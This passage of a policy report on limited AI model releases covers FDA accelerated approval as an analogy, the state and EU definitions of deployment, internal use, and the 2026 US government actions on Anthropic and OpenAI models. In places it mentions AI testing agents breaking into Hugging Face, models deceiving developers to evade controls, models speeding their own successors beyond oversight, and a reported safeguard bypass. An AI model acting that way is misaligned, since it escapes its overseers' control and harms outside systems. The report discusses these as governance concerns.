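| Still undecided, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others. Only 20 uses were shown to help patients live longer or better, but 29 got regular approval, so at least nine got it without that evidence. The FDA often accepted evidence that a drug delayed the growth of a cancer, which may or may not help the patient. Across the whole study's 48 conversions, it relied on overall survival in 19 and on the time before the cancer got worse in 21.

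*Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019) reports a less favourable result for an older and larger group of 93 cancer drug uses approved between 1992 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them, or about 20%. The other drugs may still have benefited patients, because some of the trials were incomplete and survival is a demanding measure. The study also covers only cancer, and the best-known success of accelerated approval is the HIV drugs for which the FDA created it.

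Conversion was common, so companies generally did not stop working once they had accelerated approval. The cancer studies also show that a product can pass the last gate without the evidence most people would expect. An AI developer could similarly widen access after a test that measures the wrong thing.

#### Why withdrawal was slow

The power to withdraw a drug is less useful if the regulator can't use it quickly. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a large trial found that the drug did not work. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the approval ended only in 2023.

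Patients can also make withdrawal difficult. In 1996, the FDA gave accelerated approval to midodrine, a drug for low blood pressure on standing. Its benefit had still not been adequately confirmed in 2010, when the FDA proposed withdrawing it. Patients and doctors who relied on the drug objected, and it stayed on the market. Vetted users of an AI model might object too if a developer tried to end a limited release, especially if they had built their security work around the model.

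The FDA began removing cancer drugs faster even before Congress changed the law. Liu and colleagues found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period they studied, while the time to conversion to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Faster withdrawal suggests that a determined regulator can achieve a lot with existing powers, though a company that expects to lose may also withdraw a drug voluntarily.

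#### What Congress changed in 2022

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law in December 2022, deals with several of these problems:

- The FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards.
- It must specify the conditions for the trial by the time of approval. These can include enrolment targets, milestones and a target completion date.
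- Companies must report on progress about every six months. Previously they reported once a year.
- The FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval, with a chance for the company to appeal and for the public to comment.
- A company that fails to pursue its trial with due diligence breaks the law.

Starting the trial early may be the most valuable of these changes. A company can enrol patients before the drug is widely available, and it will have spent part of the trial's budget by the time sales begin. In the illustration, if the company has already spent 15 of the 20, it has only 5 left to spend. A company certain of success would then gain 95 whether it finished or stopped the trial, so even a small threat of withdrawal would be enough to make finishing the better choice.

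The older cohorts can't show whether the reform works, because the FDA approved those drugs years before it. Confirmatory trials often take several years, so a fair comparison of approvals before and after 2022 also takes time.

### How far the comparison goes

| | Accelerated drug approval | Limited release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets early access | Patients whose doctors prescribe the drug | Organisations or people the developer accepts |
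| Who sets the final standard | The FDA | Usually the developer |
| Who can withdraw the product | The FDA or the company | The developer, if it hosts the model |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the patients who take the drug, and whoever pays for it | Customers, and people who never used the model |
| What the remaining work does | Tests a drug that stays the same | Can change the model and its safeguards |
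| How long the product keeps its value | Often many years | Often months or less |

The last row may explain why developers widened access to AI models within days while some drug trials ran years late. Developers may have kept limited releases short more because of competition and their models' falling value than because they were eager to meet a safety standard. If progress slowed and models kept their value for longer, limited releases might start to look more like accelerated approvals.

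The drug record is discouraging for enforcement in AI. Many trials ran late even though the FDA could set the standard, demand a trial and withdraw the product. An AI developer in a limited release usually faces no outside body with all three powers.

The difference in who bears the harm makes that worse. A patient with advanced cancer may reasonably accept an uncertain drug, because the alternative is also bad and most of the risk is the patient's own. When a stranger gets a model to write an exploit, the harm can fall on the owner of an unpatched computer, who never agreed to the risk.

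Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether a government could regulate frontier models as the FDA regulates drugs, by requiring certain experiments and deciding whether to permit sales based partly on the results. They think simply copying the FDA's approach would suit AI poorly, for several reasons.

A frontier model is hard to define as a product because it changes when the developer retrains it, loosens a filter or gives it new tools. A tablet has a fixed chemical composition, so a trial of one batch is evidence about the next. If Fable 5 passed a trial, a regulator would still have to decide whether Fable 5.2 was the same product, and whether a customer's agent built on it needed its own trial.

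The harms of AI models are also harder to list in advance than those of drugs. Researchers running a drug trial can count deaths and side effects among patients, and can calculate how many patients they need. Carpenter and Ezell describe deep uncertainty about AI harms, where people may not know which harms to measure or how likely they are. A confirmatory trial for a model could finish on time without measuring the harms that matter.

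They add that AI risks may spread from one person or system to others, and that many actors share the work of building and running a model. For example, Amazon's cloud service sells access to Astra, and its customers connect the model to their own software. A regulator that dealt only with OpenAI would miss some of what happens to Astra afterwards, while a drug maker controls much more of what the patient takes.

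Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and suggest that regulators could learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods. The 2022 drug reforms that are easiest to apply to AI are those that don't require a perfect final test. A developer could start the safety work for general release before giving its first customers limited access, publish milestones for that work, and report on them every few weeks rather than every six months, since some frontier models are on sale for less than six months.

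## What counts as a release: previews, internal use and legal definitions

Under most rules, a company's duties to test a model or report on it begin when the company releases or "deploys" the model. The company can therefore delay these duties by calling an offering a preview or an experiment, or by keeping the model in-house.

The point at which legal requirements begin can change what the developer does. In the earlier example, meeting the release standard costs 70, and the developer gains 30 by finishing and 40 by staying limited. Suppose 15 of the 70 goes to legally required tests and documents. If the law requires them only at general release, the developer stays limited. If it requires them as soon as anyone outside has access, the gain from staying limited falls to 25, below the 30 from finishing, so the developer finishes.

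Starting the duties early can also discourage small trials. A trial worth 10 would fall 5 short of covering its costs, unless the developer learned enough from it to make up the difference. The developer might then keep the model in-house for longer, where no outside user can report its faults. The definition of release should therefore include previews, but small previews should require little paperwork.

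### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled as experimental, without publishing a model card, the document in which it usually describes a model's safety tests. The card was still missing 15 days later, when Fortune (2025) asked Google about it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that companies had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023, and again in 2024 when they agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct.

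Google later published the card, but the complaint continued. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British parliamentarians accused the company on 29 August of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at an international summit in 2024. The activist group PauseAI published their open letter. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledges that the commitments were voluntary.

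Google DeepMind replied to TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. The institute's tests could therefore help Google fix problems but could not affect its decision to release the model.

The reply deals with whether Google tested the model, but much of the complaint was about when the public could see the results. The parliamentarians had the better argument on that point, and they sensibly asked Google for a specific timeline for future safety reports. A company that promises a report without a date can publish it weeks after people start using the model and still claim to have kept its promise.

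An "experimental" label can help if it warns users to expect faults. But it does not make the model less useful to someone who wants to misuse it, so it is a poor reason to delay a safety report.

Developers can publish documentation with a limited release. OpenAI described its jailbreak testing when it announced the GPT-5.6 Sol preview, but it later launched GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing that model's system card.

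### California and New York

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law. California did so in September 2025, six months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts a frontier model as deployed once the developer lets a third party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. The definition doesn't depend on the price, the number of users or what the developer calls the offering. It excludes access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model.

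A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If such a law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish its report by 25 March.

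A preview for selected customers therefore normally triggers the duty to report, but the exception for evaluation could cause disputes. Suppose fifty firms get a free trial, use the model in their daily work and send the developer a page of comments each week. The developer could call this an evaluation, but the firms would mostly be using the model for their own purposes. If they paid for access, the developer's claim would be even weaker.

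SB 53 does much less to regulate the expansion of access after a preview. Once the developer has published its report, it can extend access from fifty firms to the whole public without publishing another, unless it has substantially modified the model. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial enough to require a new report. The law reduces the incentive to call a release a preview, but it does not create a second release gate.

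The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would define modification more broadly to include significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights, if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Expanding access to a model from fifty firms to everyone might qualify, although the bill does not list that example.

SB 53 has lighter rules for internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of a model, and how they review their safeguards before deciding to deploy it or "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. A developer does not need the state's permission to start using the model internally.

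New York originally went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, with exceptions for training, developing or evaluating the model. The bill prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

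Under that definition, a company could not have avoided the prohibition by keeping a model in-house. The wording also seems to have covered a company that used one model to write code for its successor, because the exception for development applied only to the model itself. Staff could still have used a model to evaluate other frontier models without triggering these duties.

The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the definition of "deploy" with California's and dropped the prohibition. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

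Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the amendment added a duty to send the state summaries of assessments of the risks from using models internally. New York is slightly stricter than California because the state must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns and represents them before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York. This filing makes them easier to contact but does not test whether the model is safe.

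Neither state lists staged access as a safeguard, and a developer gets no explicit legal credit for starting with fifty firms instead of the public. The developer could still include staged access among the measures in its safety framework, and it must disclose general restrictions on use in its transparency report.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024), a company places a general-purpose model on the market when it first makes the model available on the EU market, whether or not it charges. A free beta therefore counts. A preview for selected European customers probably counts too, since the definition sets no minimum number of users. A preview confined to American firms might not count, so a developer could have a reason to run its first trial outside Europe.

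The act imposes extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how these providers can show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. They also send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office by then, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

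Under the code, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable has to reduce them before going ahead, and staging access is one way to do so, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer can therefore argue that a model is safe enough because only fifty firms will have it.

That argument no longer holds once the fifty-first firm, or the public, gets access. The code partly addresses this by requiring lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, and it suggests changes in user access as one trigger. If the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely or repeat the full assessment. This is closer to a release gate than anything in the two state laws. But the company chooses the trigger points and only has to describe and justify them, so two signatories could run evaluations at very different points.

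Whether the AI Act covers internal use is less clear. One of the act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, exempts models used for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also excludes models with systemic risk from the exemption.

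The EU AI Act's obligations may not cover internal use, because a model may have to be on the market before they begin. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls this an open question. One argument for including internal use is that a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". If the company builds a model with systemic risk into a tool for its staff in Paris, the Commission's guidance implies that it has also placed the model on the market. The argument is harder to apply if only staff in California use the tool.

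The main obstacle is an exception for systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo concludes that the act covers internal deployment except in those cases, and that it also excludes testing a model before internal deployment. On this reading, the act would cover a general assistant for a developer's engineers and lawyers, but might not cover a model built only to carry out AI research, even though that use causes some of the greatest concern.

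| Law | Does a preview for selected customers trigger duties? | Does internal use? | Is staged access a named safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, unless its main purpose is development or evaluation | Yes, but mainly confidential reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | Yes, with similar exceptions | Yes, the same duties as for outside access | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, as in California | Yes, mainly confidential reports and a registration | No |
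| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if customers are in the EU | Disputed | Yes, in the code |

### Harm before release

A model has most of its abilities by the end of training, before its developer releases it. If it can find unknown software flaws for customers, it can already find them for staff. Anyone who steals the weights also gets those abilities, even if the model is unreleased. In the 2025 paper discussed earlier, METR made this general case against relying on tests before public deployment.

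Pistillo draws on a 2025 paper by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which examines how companies might use a model that only they can access. The model might help staff with ordinary work, or it might act as a virtual colleague and run large projects by itself. More autonomy speeds up the work but gives people less chance to notice mistakes.

The greatest concern is models that help design and train their successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, abilities might grow faster than the company can test them, and people might no longer understand or control the result. A company could complete much of this process without releasing anything. Even when it plans a release, it can have the model internally for a long time first. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

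A model can cause harm outside the company that develops it, even before release. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a gate on external release could not have prevented the break-in.

It is also unclear whether the two state laws would require a company to report a similar incident. Under both, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injured nobody and did modest damage might meet none of these conditions.

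The 2025 version of the RAISE Act had a wider definition, which included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. These definitions are better suited to warning a regulator early, since a company can learn a lot from a failure that hurts nobody.

A developer must run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a rule requiring proof of safety before any internal use would prevent the tests that might provide that proof. A more practical gate would come between testing in a closed environment and wider use by staff. The developer could add another before letting the model change important code or work on its successor. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that the testing environment also needs its own security requirements.

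Internal use should have a standard, but it should differ from the one for public release, because internal use usually exposes fewer people to a model and the developer can watch its own staff more closely than the public.

### Applying the definitions to three cases

A free public beta is a general release, whatever the developer calls it. It counts as deployment in California and, once the amended law takes effect, in New York. If people in the EU can use it, it also places the model on the market there. The argument that the beta is mainly for evaluating the model would be weak if millions of people were using it to write emails and code. Accepting that argument would let almost any company avoid the duty to report by adding a feedback button.

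Giving a model to 50 companies is a limited release, whether the companies pay or not. Both state laws would normally require a public report by the time the first company starts using the model. If the 50 are professional testers looking for dangerous behaviour, the exception for evaluation should apply. In the EU, it matters whether any of them are European customers, and a developer that has signed the code can count the small number of users as a safeguard.

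The state laws require the least of the developer when it expands access from the 50 companies to 50,000. If the model has not changed much, the original report still meets the requirement, even if it assumed that the developer knew every customer. A regulator could fix this by requiring the developer to update the report whenever it drops a restriction that its safety assessment relied on.

A model used only by its developer has been deployed internally but not released, and neither state requires a public transparency report for it. A large developer must still follow its published framework and send the confidential summaries. If a summary is due every three months, a model kept in-house for six months, as GPT-4 was, would be due to appear in about two of them. A model replaced after seven weeks could be out of use before the first summary was due. A short notice when extensive internal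 use begins would let the state ask questions while the company is still using the model.

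## How rivals and governments change the developer's choice

If a developer delays a release by three months to improve its safeguards, competitors can use that time to win its customers. A rival's release can therefore change what the developer gains by waiting.

Suppose two developers have similar models that aren't yet safe enough for the public. In this invented example, each earns 80 if both spend three months on safeguards. If both release immediately, each earns 70, because misuse drives some customers away. If only one waits, it earns 40 and the other earns 100. Each developer earns more by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 70 instead of 80.

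A rule that made both developers wait would leave both better off. The pressure to release early is weaker if customers can't easily switch providers. If a developer still earned 75 by waiting while its rival rushed, it would earn less by rushing too.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

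The argument for pausing only with a significant lead is that if a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful companies end up with the best models. But in a close race nobody has a significant lead, so a company with this policy is least likely to pause when competition is fiercest. The company also has to assess its own lead, and it has an obvious incentive to underestimate it.

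Under the policy described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

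OpenAI's clause makes some sense, since blocking a request achieves little once a rival's model answers it. But a second poorly protected model can still add to the harm, because an attacker banned by one company can turn to the other. And if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the minimum safeguards for all of them. The best part of the clause is the requirement to announce any change, since it gives outsiders something to check.

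### How long open-weight models leave for defence

Competitors that publish their weights also limit how long a defensive window can last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of six to nine months.

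The difference affects whether users can install patches before an open-weight model with similar abilities arrives. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about 10 weeks on average to ship a patch, and users take about nine more to install it, for a total of about 19 weeks. If the open-weight model arrived after four months, or about 17 weeks, most users would still be exposed to an average flaw. Six months would leave about seven weeks to spare. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the four months ended in early August, while nine months would last until early January 2027.

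These comparisons are rough, because the average lag in general ability may differ from the lag in writing exploits. Restricting access may also lengthen the lag. Leicht notes that fast followers such as DeepSeek reportedly owe part of their success to distillation, which requires more or less unrestricted access to the model they imitate. A developer that admits only fifty firms makes distillation harder.

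Approved customers have less reason to pay for a limited release once a comparable open-weight model exists. Competition can therefore end a limited release even if the developer set no condition for ending it. But this may happen before the developer has finished the safeguards, because competition makes them seem pointless.

### Who gains when access is scarce

Restricting access to a model can help companies that already have an advantage. According to Leicht, security start-ups and allied governments found only a limited selection of US companies on Anthropic's list of partners for Mythos Preview. He expects firms that can afford lawyers and lobbyists to be among those that get early access in future.

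Leicht also worries about how governments might use control over access. The United States could give American firms priority access to the output of American models, or threaten to withhold a model from an ally to win an unrelated trade dispute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, might want to know which software flaws a new model can find so it can exploit them before anyone fixes them. These motives are speculative, but the conflict of interest is real, and the US government later put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models need review.

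One of Leicht's remedies is for allied countries to offer cheap electricity to American data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A company that broke the agreement would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. This would give the ally some leverage, but only over companies that want to build there.

The Stimson Center, a foreign policy research institute in Washington, objects that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while diverting attention and money from repairing vulnerable systems. It points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

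Restricting a model does not have to reduce repair work, however. A government can cut the cybersecurity budget without restricting any model, and a defensive window is useful because it gives people time to make repairs. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its objection applies much more strongly to a restriction that continues after defenders have stopped using the time well.

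Restrictions can also affect people who do have access. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it normally told users if a sensitive request had been sent to a weaker model, but it rerouted requests that looked like attempts at distillation without telling them. A researcher could therefore have published a test of Fable 5 that partly measured another model. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but outsiders could get the problem corrected only because they knew about it.

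### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its own model dangerous may frighten governments, attract customers, or both. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". O'Brien reports that Sacks said this got everyone very worried, but conceded that there was "some truth to it".

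Leicht thinks OpenAI's decision to limit its own cyber model dispelled the hope that the Mythos restriction was just marketing. OpenAI usually prefers wider releases, so its decision is some evidence that the danger was real, but the company could also have been copying a successful marketing tactic. The flaws that outside maintainers confirmed and fixed are better evidence.

Anthropic could have had both motives. A true warning can be good publicity, so a commercial benefit does not show that the warning was false. The more useful test is whether the company makes sacrifices it would avoid if its only aim were marketing, such as turning away paying customers.

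The events of June 2026 made such a warning riskier for the developer. The government's intervention took two of Anthropic's products off the market, and some of Trump's allies blamed the company for the increased government scrutiny. Before June, a developer might have expected a frightening announcement to bring mostly free publicity. Now it also has to consider that officials may believe the announcement and act on it.

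### The case against restricting open models

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Its measure of risk includes how likely and serious the harm is and how confident people are in those estimates, so a frightening but highly uncertain forecast would not justify a ban.

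The first reason is that a developer's safeguards are one of several protections against disaster. After someone has misused a model, banks can still block fraudulent payments, security companies can repair flaws, and firms that make DNA can screen orders.

The second reason is dependence. If the best models are available only through a few companies, everyone else has to rent them on those companies' terms. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* calls this "digital feudalism". With an open model, a hospital can keep patient data on its own computers and adapt the model to its work. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

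Laws that seem neutral can also favour closed models. A rule that makes developers responsible for later misuse is easier to follow if they host the model than if they publish its weights.

In August 2025, part of this case rested on the claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That part is now weaker. By 2026, models could find and exploit thousands of serious software flaws, so the evidence for restricting at least that ability is much stronger. This doesn't affect the argument about dependence, which gets stronger as models become more useful.

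*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts some release gates, suggesting that governments could require outside evaluations before release, shared results, and a written explanation of the release decision. It also notes that companies were already converging on a compromise in which they publish weaker models and keep their best ones closed. For example, OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS two days before the more capable GPT-5. This works like a staged release across different models, and people who need open weights always get an older one.

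### The US government's actions in June 2026

#### The executive order

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days.

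The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to do two things within 60 days. The first was to create a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities, with the NSA's director deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models". The second was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

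- ask the government whether a model is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model "to other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order places this review before the first limited release, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. It does not set out a second review before the developer opens the model to everyone. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

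The government said it aimed to get secure technology into use quickly without burdensome regulation. The order also created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The clearinghouse partly addresses the Stimson Center's complaint that the order's cybersecurity measures were vague.

#### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

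The US government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had shown it even a narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result, according to The National. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to express concern.

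Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the action had a factual basis. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose.

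Stamos was right to ask whether the jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, since that would be a good reason to withdraw the model. But the government may have had evidence he hadn't seen, and because it published none, outsiders couldn't settle the dispute.

Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the administration added to the suspicion. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A published test would have made it easier to tell whether the directive was a response to a real security concern, a way to punish a critic, or both.

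#### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would go first to about 20 customers cleared by the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a simple process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI said its participation was voluntary.

The government was concerned that advanced cyber abilities might reach criminals or hostile states. OpenAI agreed that the model had made its strongest gains in cybersecurity, but said it had not reached the company's Critical level. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

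OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process "the long-term default". It agreed to take part because it thought doing so was the surest way to a wider release within weeks, and because it wanted to help develop a repeatable process for later models. That position is reasonable, but giving in once to get a product released makes it easier for the government to ask again.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest model, without a law or oversight. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". The government published no criteria and offered no appeal process, which supports their criticism. A customer the government rejected would not know what to change.

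The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it has more safeguards. This makes sense if the government was relying on who the users were rather than on what the model would refuse to do.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, 19 days after shutting them off. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

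### The review framework by December 2026

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but still not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the secret AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials had previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A small company could therefore have to compete with OpenAI without knowing the rules that OpenAI had helped shape.

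By early November, the administration had declined to produce key documents in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that sued, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Later that month, Tam, in *United States*, described the federal approach as largely voluntary and noted that bills to require evaluations before deployment had not become law.

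The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is a separate agreement about internal controls and audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that the companies signed voluntarily. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures may make models safer, but they don't determine when a developer may widen access.

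The government's ability to test models is also uncertain. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal centre for testing AI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The NSA can measure cyber abilities without the centre, but testing for other risks, such as agents that exceed their permissions, also requires expertise.

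### What the developer stands to gain

Government review could push developers in three directions. Some of the effects have already happened, while others are predictions.

| Incentive | Observed in 2026 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a model only to approved partners | OpenAI launched Sol this way, and Anthropic brought Mythos 5 back this way | Developers stay with approved partners when they could go further |
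| Understate a model's abilities | Political allies of the president blamed Anthropic for its warnings | Developers test less thoroughly or report less |
| Invest in evidence of safety | Anthropic worked with officials before they approved Fable 5, and OpenAI continued testing Sol during its preview | Better evidence leads to faster approval |

#### Approved partners

The main danger is that the developer's safety work may no longer be enough to secure general release. Take the earlier case in which general release is worth 100, meeting the standard costs 70, and a limited release is worth 20. A developer that is sure of permission finishes the safety work. But suppose the government might arbitrarily refuse permission after the developer has spent the 70, leaving it with only the limited release. Finishing is then worthwhile only if the chance of permission is above 87.5%.

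The first case did not match this prediction. OpenAI opened Sol to the public 13 days after the preview began. It had spent months preparing for a wide release and expected permission within weeks, so it had little reason to stop. The effect should be stronger for a developer that hasn't yet paid for the safeguards, especially if it has just seen the government shut down a competitor.

The wait before the first limited release also reduces the time a model is available before a better one replaces it. If the replacement comes in six months, a 14-day review takes up about 8% of that time, a 30-day review about 16%, and a 90-day review about half. The loss is smaller if the government can test the model while the developer finishes its own work. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) already advises developers to consider whether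 their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

#### Understated abilities

A developer might avoid a review by testing its model less thoroughly, so that it can honestly report no alarming result. It could also describe a strong result in reassuring language. OpenAI emphasised that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. We would expect more statements like this if warnings bring restrictions, but this one may well be true, so it is not evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything.

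The best evidence against this prediction is that OpenAI publicly gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating in September, only about two months after the government had restricted Sol. A company that cared only about avoiding attention would have looked for a reason to rate Astra lower.

Independent testing can further reduce the incentive to play down a model's abilities. If the NSA runs its own benchmarks, a developer gains little by publicly understating the abilities they measure. However, the framework is voluntary, so a developer could decline to submit a model. Declining carries a risk, because the government showed with its June directive that it can use other powers against a model it distrusts.

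#### Evidence that speeds approval

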